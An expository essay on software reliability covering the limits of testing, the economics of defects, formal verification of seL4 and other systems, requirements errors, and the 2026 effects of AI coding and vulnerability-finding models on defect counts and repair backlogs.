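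Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing. A program that fails once in a billion hours would run on one machine for an average of 114,000 years before its first failure. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement of at most a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

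Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe after a program has run for a while without failing. If the person has no other information, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is:

**chance of no failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)**

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. The exact numbers depend on how the person represents having no information, but no reasonable choice makes another billion failure-free hours likely.

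Claiming more requires other evidence, such as the team's ability. Even an excellent record provides less confidence than one might expect. If a team's past n projects have all met the requirement, and nothing else is known about its chances, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and that somebody could tell whether the old ones had met the requirement.

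Extrapolating from observed failures doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used records of six experimental programs to predict how many bugs developers would have to remove to meet the ten-hour requirement. In one program, removing the first five bugs had cut the probability of failure from 98% per input to 0.12%. At that rate, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

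Running several versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't help testers much either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

Testing can sometimes show that software is reliable enough. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to work at least 999 times out of 1,000. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough to support that level of reliability with 95% confidence. Testers can also try every possible input if there are few enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test system that ran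 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could try a million inputs in under an hour and every value of a 32-bit number in about five months, but trying every combination of two such numbers would take 1.8 billion years.

A program may be more reliable than anyone can show. A very able team might write flight software with no dangerous defects, but tests alone could not distinguish it from software that will fail once in a million hours.

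### How much correctness to buy

Most software doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, and making it so would waste money. *Ultra-reliable software* (Cook, 2016) describes building ultra-reliable software and building ordinary software as almost entirely different professions. Ordinary methods would be disastrous for a flight control system, and extreme caution would be economically disastrous when it's acceptable for the software to fail fairly often.

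*The Economics of Software Correctness*, an essay from the makers of the testing tool Hypothesis, argues that programmers already know how to write very nearly correct software, but that customers won't pay or wait for it. A well-run company therefore looks for defects until finding the next one would cost more than letting users find it. The essay concludes that the best way to improve software is to make defects cheaper to find. The toolmakers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

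It also means that greater ability may not reduce the number of defects that reach users. Suppose that an hour of testing costs $100 and finds 1% of the remaining defects, and that each defect costs the company $1,000 if it reaches users. Testing pays for itself as long as more than ten defects remain. A team that starts with 1,000 defects will stop after about 460 hours, with ten left. A team of much better programmers that starts with 100 will stop after about 230 hours, also with ten left. The better programmers save 230 hours, which the company can spend on new features, but users get the same number of defects.

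A team that was better at finding defects would ship fewer of them. If it found 2% an hour instead of 1%, it would keep looking until only five were left. Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and real defects aren't equally easy to find. Still, the example shows how a company could hire much better programmers and get a larger product rather than a more reliable one.

Customers may well prefer the larger product, because they can see its features before they buy but not its defects, and most failures do little harm. *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* analysed 386,381 articles published between 1980 and 2012, and most described nothing worse than frustration, confusion or a delay of a few hours. Newspapers tend to ignore trivial problems, so the typical failure is probably even milder.

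There is some evidence that engineers use improvements in this way. Littlewood and Strigini note that designers sometimes replace hardware with software to make a system more reliable, but then often use software's flexibility to add functions, which puts that reliability at risk. Butler and Finelli describe a similar history in control systems. The first digital systems did the same jobs as the equipment they replaced, but cheap computing power soon led to larger, more complex systems with more errors.

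In both cases the designers had gained better technology rather than more capable colleagues, so this is only indirect evidence about ability. Fenton and Ohlsson's switching system had almost the same fault density in both releases, 6.4 and 6.6 faults per KLOC. This could be because the company always stopped at the level of quality its customers would accept, or because its staff and methods stayed the same. A better test would be to follow teams of known ability and record how much they build and how many defects they ship.

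The argument also depends on who decides what the software should do. NASA decided what the Shuttle software would do and paid for reliability, so its developers had little reason to use their skill to add features. Skilled teams are most likely to trade reliability for features when they compete for customers who notice new features more than defects.

### Projects that stay small

Some skilled developers choose to limit what their programs do, as Bernstein did with qmail and Knuth with TeX. Neither had to satisfy customers who would leave for a program with more features, which probably made that choice easier.

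The benefit is greatest when a program is small enough that it may well have no defects. Suppose a team delivers one defect per 1,000 lines of code, Humphrey's figure for the most orderly organisations, and the defects are scattered at random. A 100-line program then has a 90% chance of having none, a 1,000-line program 37%, and a 10,000-line program about 1 in 22,000. A program with no defects never fails. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends Bishop and Bloomfield's theory to this case and finds that a program with a good chance of having no defects can have a high chance of running without failure for any future period. For a large program, which almost certainly has defects, the chance of running without failure keeps falling as the period gets longer.

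Greater ability can therefore substantially raise a small program's chance of having no defects, but not a large one's. If the team halved its defect density, a 1,000-line program's chance of having no defects would rise from 37% to 61%. A million-line program would have about 500 defects instead of 1,000, and its chance of having none would still be practically zero.

Many useful programs can't be that small because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, every application needs some minimum amount of complexity. But designers can sometimes keep the part that has to be right small, even if the rest is large. *Five Nine Problems* recommends writing new, simple code for the common cases and passing anything doubtful to older code that already handles the difficult ones. The new code then needs to handle only the cases it accepts, but its test for doubtful cases has to be almost perfect.

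## Formal proof and errors in the specification

Tests try only some of a program's possible inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone writes the specification in a precise logical language, along with a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then checks whether each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones. If every step does, the program meets its specification, however careless the programmer was, but the specification may be wrong.

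### What a proof covers

Suppose a routine sorts numbers by inserting them one at a time into an initially empty list, each just before the first larger number. Its specification requires the output to be in ascending order. The proof is that an empty list is in order and each insertion keeps the list in order, so the output is in order for every input. Testing could never show this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

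This specification mistakenly omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, so a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list would also pass. The table shows some attempts to repair the specification and what a faulty routine could still return for the list 3, 1, 3.

| The specification requires | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | An empty list |
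| Ascending order and the same number of items | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same again, using only values from the input and leaving none out | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | None |

Even the last version allows a routine that takes a thousand years or needs more memory than the computer has.

One ordinary test would have exposed the empty list, because the tester would have expected 1, 3, 3. Tests cover few inputs, but each test compares the program's output with an answer that somebody worked out separately, so tests can catch specification errors that a proof would miss.

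In the accounting formula, a complete proof is a check that removes every departure from the specification but few errors in the specification itself. Suppose developers introduce 900 defects in the code and 100 in the specification, and the proof catches only those in the code. Programmers who were twice as careful would introduce 450 defects in the code, but the finished program would still have the 100 from the specification. They would save time, because every coding defect delays the proof, but only a better specification would reduce the number of defects that reach users.

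### What it cost to verify seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that designing and writing the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 2.2 person-years, and proving them correct took about 20. Nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only six person-years.

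Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof is 200,000 lines long and verifies 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

Leaving out the reusable tools, seL4 took about 1.5 person-years per thousand lines. The Space Shuttle's software took more than nine, although that figure includes years of maintenance and mission work. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team, puts seL4's cost at under $400 a line. A similar kernel without a proof cost a half to a third as much.

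The project also shows how many mistakes experts make. Specialists wrote the C code from a very detailed design, yet it had 160 known defects, or about 18 per KLOC. Student projects and work on a second version found only 16 of them before the main verification work began, and the proof found the other 144. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the design, or places that someone had forgotten to update. Many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

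Proof can also expose some errors in the specification. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, counted about 150 bugs in the design and another 150 in the specification. The team noticed them because the proof would not go through, for example where a check on a user's input was missing. But if the code and the specification agree on the wrong behaviour, the proof can still go through. Klein and colleagues concede this, but point out that the specification is easier to reason about than the code and a third as long when both are written in the same notation. They also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and about 1,800 lines of start-up and low-level code were correct.

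Changes to a verified program can take a lot of work. Adding one simple function to seL4 took a day, and repairing the proof took less than a week. A set of larger features took several months to write, and verifying the program again took one and a half to two person-years. A company that releases monthly updates could not have verified them this way in 2009.

### Where verified software still fails

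A verified kernel depends on the compiler that translates it, and compilers have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

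One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proof is eight times as long as the compiler. Csmith found bugs only in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. The researchers tested it for about six years of processor time and, as *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) recounts, found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but that can't explain why CompCert did so much better than the rest.

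In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers and uses a protocol, or set of rules, to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The researchers read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

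| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
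| Protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to program. The researchers found 12 serious protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes.

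The IronFleet bug is a real case of the sorting problem. The program recognised repeated requests and ignored the copies, but the specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. If the requests had been bank transfers, the altered program could have paid some of them twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. Able people who had thought hard about the specification still disagreed about what it should contain.

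A verified part can fail only if somebody makes a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or tools. This gives good protection when the two mistakes are unrelated, but much less when the same misunderstanding causes both, just as a second reviewer adds little if they overlook the same defects as the first.

In a mailing-list thread named after the study, Derek Jones (2017) objected that researchers should compare verification with other methods given the same resources. The objection is fair, because nobody knows how reliable seL4 would have been if the team had spent 20 person-years on reviews and tests instead. Reviews might have caught many of the typing errors, but they would not have given a guarantee for every input.

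### How AI has changed the cost

For decades, few people could write such proofs, and they needed years to do so. In mid-2025, language models still struggled with CLEVER, a set of tasks requiring fully verified programs, according to *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025). By October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, and the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives its scale.

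EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for libraries that already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

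The guarantee also applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. It doesn't cover uses of a library that the test programs don't exercise. Some of these limits may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most servers. Like Anthropic's, this proof is about the machine instructions themselves, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

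AI is suited to writing formal proofs because, as the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense. The proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. No such checker exists to catch omissions in a specification.

These few weeks aren't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because the seL4 team proved much more. They showed that the kernel does what its specification describes in every situation. Anthropic showed that the test programs don't crash, a standard an image library could meet while producing the wrong images.

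AI can also prove that a program behaves in more specific ways. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged and saved no space would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents proved other properties as well.

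In the blog's test, Claude attacked lean-zip without the proofs or any hint that the code was verified. After 105 million test runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one defect in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had not verified, and another in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language the agents had used. These results closely match the earlier studies of CompCert and distributed systems, even though AI wrote both the program and the proofs.

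### Whether good specifications are now the shortage

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to specifications and models of how the surrounding system behaves. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but the evidence supports their claim for most of what users want from a program.

Much of the difficulty didn't arise for the 123 libraries. "It doesn't crash" means almost the same thing for every program, and the fuzz tests already showed where to apply it, so nobody had to decide what each library was for. Other defects break a program's own rules without crashing it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely detect these defects because the rules are often implicit. A proof can't rule them out either until somebody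 writes the rules down.

AI can help to write specifications as well as proofs. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines how the language behaves. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean versions of 4,071 CPython functions, test them against the original and prove things about them. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for defects that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. To write the proofs, the agents had to state what happens in odd cases that the manual barely covers.

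But a specification copied from a program also copies the program's mistakes. The agents could recognise a crash as a defect because nobody wants one. If Python gave a strange answer in some rare case without crashing, the copy would give the same answer, and somebody would have to decide whether it was right.

Automating proofs could make it easier to find gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program and checks whether it still passes verification. Replacing the sorting routine with one that returns an empty list would reveal the missing requirement, because the program would still pass. Trying thousands of damaged versions was rarely practical when people had to repair proofs by hand, but AI should make it much easier. Somebody still has to judge which of the changes that pass are harmful, and the IronFleet developers disagreed with the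 researchers about that.

Software companies are starting to shift people's attention from code to specifications. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, has people agree on what a program should do, while a proof replaces much of the line-by-line checking. So AI seems to be easing the shortage of people who can write proofs, which makes the remaining shortage of people who know precisely what a program should do more important. That shortage is manageable for a sorting routine, but may be insoluble for the behaviour of an AI system.

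The word "verified" can hide this problem from customers. Keles (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Customers need to know which properties the developers proved and what they assumed.

### How much harm comes from wrong requirements

*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a mission came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Few of them came from coding slips inside a single module.

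These results partly reflect when engineers found the errors. They found all 387 while integrating the systems and testing them as a whole, after programmers had checked the individual modules. Those earlier checks would have removed many coding slips but few misunderstandings about the spacecraft. Because the study covers only errors that remained after competent programming, it can't show that competent programming is unimportant.

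Nancy Leveson, who chaired the review of the Shuttle software, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that nearly all serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Typically, the people who wrote the requirements misunderstood how the surrounding equipment worked or left out a situation that later occurred. Making the program match its requirements more exactly would not have prevented such accidents.

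The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because of an omission in its software requirements. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect when it had landed, but they could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the surface. Engineers knew this, but the requirements didn't mention it. Investigators concluded that the software had most likely treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Proving that the code met those requirements would not have prevented the crash.

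Coding errors do sometimes kill people. In the 1980s, timing errors in the software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine contributed to massive overdoses. Leveson investigated that case too, and emphasised that the manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards and trusted the software too much. Requirements are also easy to blame in hindsight, because a sufficiently complete specification would have ruled out almost any accident. Coding errors matter more for security than for accidents, since attackers look for the strange inputs that trigger them. Leveson's claim is most convincing for systems like spacecraft and aircraft, whose developers have already removed most coding errors.

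### What kind of ability helps

Programming skill helps with some specification errors. A programmer who would notice that a routine ignores leap years would probably also notice when a specification does. Writing requirements in a formal language, which Lutz recommended, forces people to consider such cases and draws on the precision that good programmers have.

But nobody could have worked out from the lander's code that unfolding a leg would trigger its sensor. That took knowledge of the hardware, which the mechanical engineers had but which was missing from the software requirements. Lutz also recommended that teams talk informally more often, and that programmers and testers be told promptly when requirements changed. Both measures would help knowledge reach the people who need it, which hiring better programmers would not do.

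In Beaver's small study of NASA projects, skill at requirements was linked to better code at least as strongly as programming skill was. This suggests that understanding requirements matters. Orderly methods may not replace that understanding, since Harter and colleagues found that such methods did less to prevent severe defects when the requirements were unclear.

A team with too few people who understand the problem can't easily make up for this with proofs, because the proofs would start from the same misunderstanding. It would probably gain more from asking an engineer who knows the equipment to look for situations the specification leaves out. The engineer doesn't need to know how to program, as long as the specification is clear enough for someone outside the team to follow.

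## Defects in software written and checked by AI

AI systems that write code are a new kind of developer, and their ability has risen far faster than any person's. More than twice as many security flaws were published between January and mid-November 2026 as in all of 2025, even though software should be getting less buggy if more capable developers leave fewer defects.

These facts are consistent because the number of newly published flaws depends on how quickly people find defects as well as how quickly developers write them. AI has changed the rates of writing, finding and repairing defects by very different amounts.

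### How often AI-written code falls short

Early studies found that AI often wrote insecure code. In 2025, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by people and by three language models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security flaws. The same year, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models coding tasks that could be solved securely or insecurely, and 45% of the answers were insecure. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no more secure. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

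Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, has since tested much stronger models, using a test described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code, wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The model gets a short description of the task, much as a human contributor would. The maintainers also listed the requirements for a good answer. Some of these are "blockers", meaning that the maintainers would refuse any change that failed one. An answer that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other answer is scored by how many of the remaining requirements it meets.

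Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the AI has to work out more of the requirements for itself. For example, the description may mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug also exists in another. The table compares some models' scores on the two most recent versions.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Second score as a share of the first |
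|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

Opus 5.5 scored about 1.2 times as much as Kimi K3 on the easier version and 2.6 times as much on the harder one. A weaker model can do well on small, clear tasks but fall far behind when the work is larger and the instructions leave more out. Similarly, nearly all the professionals Jørgensen hired solved the easiest task, but few solved the hardest.

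Progress has been quick. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 49.1% on the harder version, the highest score in the company's comparison. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%.

An answer can fail because of a maintenance problem that no user would notice, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that half of the model's code is defective. In one task from the first version, a model had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but the answer failed a blocker because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the warning to different places.

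FrontierCode doesn't grade people either, so it can't show whether AI writes more defects than they do. Limited evidence suggests that human code would also lose marks. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted. Checks often found subtle problems in the accepted changes, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole that the maintainers had missed.

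A direct measurement would trace each reported defect to whoever wrote the faulty lines, as Rahman and Devanbu did for human programmers. But project records often don't show which lines came from AI. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the maintainer who writes as spf13 describes trying an AI coding agent, Jules, which submitted changes under the maintainer's own name. Anyone studying that project's history would count those changes as human work.

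Average quality also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. In *It's time to be right*, Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services, argues that defects will limit how widely people can use AI agents more than any lack of capability will. Brooker distinguishes between how often an agent makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Many people can use an agent for small scripts and experiments if its mistakes are frequent but harmless. If they are rare but serious, only experts can use it safely, because someone has to understand the program well enough to catch them. Brooker would like benchmarks to record the severity of failures, which a single pass or fail result doesn't show.

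Even if AI writes fewer defects per line, users may not see fewer in total. A team that halves its defects per line with AI but writes three times as much code will introduce 50% more defects than before. The number that reach users depends on how well the team finds and repairs them.

### Why the yearly count of new vulnerabilities doubled

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it. Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count by CVE.ICU had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

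The increase at Microsoft was much steeper. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Microsoft published about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that searches with AI account for most of this year's increase. Searching for flaws can improve greatly in four months, whereas Microsoft's programmers can't have become 14 times worse in that time, and most of the company's code already existed in June.

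Such a surge is weak evidence about new code, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a company's software contains 10,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities, its developers add 200 more each month, and searchers find 1% of the total each month. They find 102 in the first month. Then AI raises the share they find each month to 14%. The table shows what happens next, and what would happen if the developers were twice as careless and added 400 a month.

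| Month after the search improves | Found, if developers add 200 a month | Found, if developers add 400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,428 | 1,456 |
| 6 | 778 | 897 |
| 12 | 434 | 601 |
| 24 | 238 | 433 |

In the first month, code that is twice as bad raises the count by only 2%, because nearly all the flaws found are old. Two years later, when searchers have found most of the old flaws, the careless team's count is almost twice as high. In practice, the old flaws would probably run out more slowly, since some are much harder to find than others. But the surge of 2026 resembles the first row, where the count mostly reflects how good the search is.

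Changes in record-keeping have also added to the count. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue numbers, according to the website Zero Day Clock. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of those organisations have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are receiving sustained attention for the first time. All of this could happen without code getting worse. It doesn't show that AI-written code is good either, because so many old flaws would hide a modest rise or fall in the quality of new code.

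According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, that means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Talos found a smaller increase. In its figures, published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37%. The results probably differ because the two organisations use different lists.

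Flaws that AI finds seem no more useful to attackers than other flaws. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of them. Many of the rest may be hard to reach in practice, like the IBM defects that each caused a failure only once in thousands of years. Others may be too new for attackers to have used them yet.

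Stronger models find more vulnerabilities. On CVE Rediscovery, a test of known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and its successor, Mythos 5.2, scored 89.6%, so the newer model missed about half as many. This is an impressive gain in removal efficiency, or at least in the searching part of it. But the test can include only vulnerabilities that somebody has already found, so the model would probably catch a smaller share of all flaws.

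### Why repairs have fallen behind

Many more software flaws have now been found than fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source programs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 were with maintainers and Anthropic had yet to report 193.

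These numbers come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an openly hostile review by a company with its own security business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) also gives the number of the model's findings that people had reviewed. Together, the two sources allow a rough comparison of how fast each step went during the autumn.

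| Step | Increase | Period | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a possible vulnerability | 11,813 | 8 September to 2 November | 215 |
| People outside Anthropic review one | 1,368 | 26 August to 2 November | 20 |
| Ledger marks one as fixed | 15 | 8 September to 2 November | 0.3 |

The model was finding possible vulnerabilities more than ten times as fast as people were reviewing them, so making it search faster would only have added to the backlog awaiting review.

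The last row exaggerates the problem. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the ledger can miss recent repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 open-source vulnerabilities by the end of November, which is still only about one in eight.

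The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these were probably too small to qualify for the ledger, but the total suggests that an organisation with enough staff and control over its own code can keep up with repairs.

Before fixing a flaw, open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, must work out whether the report is right, whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and whether the proposed repair would break something else. AI can draft the repair, but the maintainer remains responsible for it. Repairs also create new defects. If Jones's old figure of 7% still applied, Microsoft's 1,415 fixes in October would have introduced about 100.

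In October, Anthropic moved some of the reviewing to maintainers as well. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. This shortens Anthropic's own queue and lets maintainers hear about real flaws sooner, but they also receive the false alarms.

It is uncertain how many false alarms maintainers get. People who reviewed 6,376 of the model's finds confirmed 94.2% of them. The rate was much lower for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had looked into 34 by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet decided on the other nine, so only 24% of the reports he had judged were correct. The reviewers may have started with the most convincing finds, and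 curl may have had few flaws left after years of scrutiny. One project can't settle how common false alarms are, but it shows that the 94.2% average may be a poor guide for a particular maintainer.

Even correct reports take time to handle if there are too many. When spf13 tried the AI agent Jules, it was supposed to reduce a backlog of work but added to it instead. Jules found real problems, but each of its proposed changes needed correcting. It also submitted 120 duplicates, and the maintainer had to confirm that each one was a duplicate before closing it.

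Companies that find a vulnerability usually keep it secret for a while so that the maintainer can repair it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic is making the change because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, possibly one that an attacker is using. Anthropic accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and offers to send them suggested repairs and agree on a manageable pace.

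Attackers can exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of the program as decoys. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after those flaws received CVE numbers, and the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks in the next 23 days.

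A rare defect adds almost nothing to a program's failure rate while users trigger it only by accident. Once the defect is made public, attackers can choose the exact input that triggers it. Finding defects faster than anyone can repair them may therefore make a program less safe for a time, even though the number of defects hasn't changed.

### Whether teams can choose how many bugs to keep

In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, published in August 2026, the programmer Nolan Lawson suggested that AI lets teams choose how many bugs their programs have. Lawson says that in a complex system, AI agents will find as many bugs as anyone asks for, including subtle ones that people have overlooked for years, so a team just has to decide when to stop. He expects this to spread from security to other problems, such as slow programs and wrong results.

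The vulnerability figures support the first half of this claim, since finding vulnerabilities has become very easy for anyone with access to a good model. They support the second half only for some teams. Microsoft can assign engineers to 1,400 repairs in a month, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, resolved hundreds of problems in a single release. A volunteer with a few spare hours a week can't choose to do the same. Lawson recognises that repairs take work and describes being exhausted by AI-generated bug reports that each require careful thought about the system.

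Cheap searching also changes which bugs a sensible team leaves unrepaired, because the cost of checking and repairing them now matters more than the cost of finding them. Suppose that checking a report costs $100 and repairing a real defect costs $500. If every report is right, it is worth checking and repairing any defect that would do more than $600 of harm. If only one report in four is right, the team has to check four reports for each real defect, so the threshold rises to $900. More accurate reports would therefore make it worthwhile to repair less serious bugs.

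However, a defect's severity is hard to judge in advance. Bernstein, for example, misjudged the weakness in qmail. A team with thousands of reports will have to make many such judgements quickly.

Repairs can also make a program harder to understand. Lawson had an agent repeatedly review the code and fix everything important. This can work, but the agent tends to add a special case for every bug until the program is a tangle. He compares the result to ancient astronomers adding more circles to their model of the planets instead of noticing that the Earth goes round the Sun. People still have to ask whether a simpler design would make a whole group of bugs impossible, roughly as Bernstein did with qmail.

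Lawson had better results when an independent set of tests already existed. He had an agent write a version of IndexedDB, a system that lets websites store data in a browser. Browser makers had spent years collecting tests for every odd case they could think of, so a version that passed nearly all of them was probably close to correct. Few companies have such good tests for their own products. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both, just as two similar reviewers can overlook the same defect.

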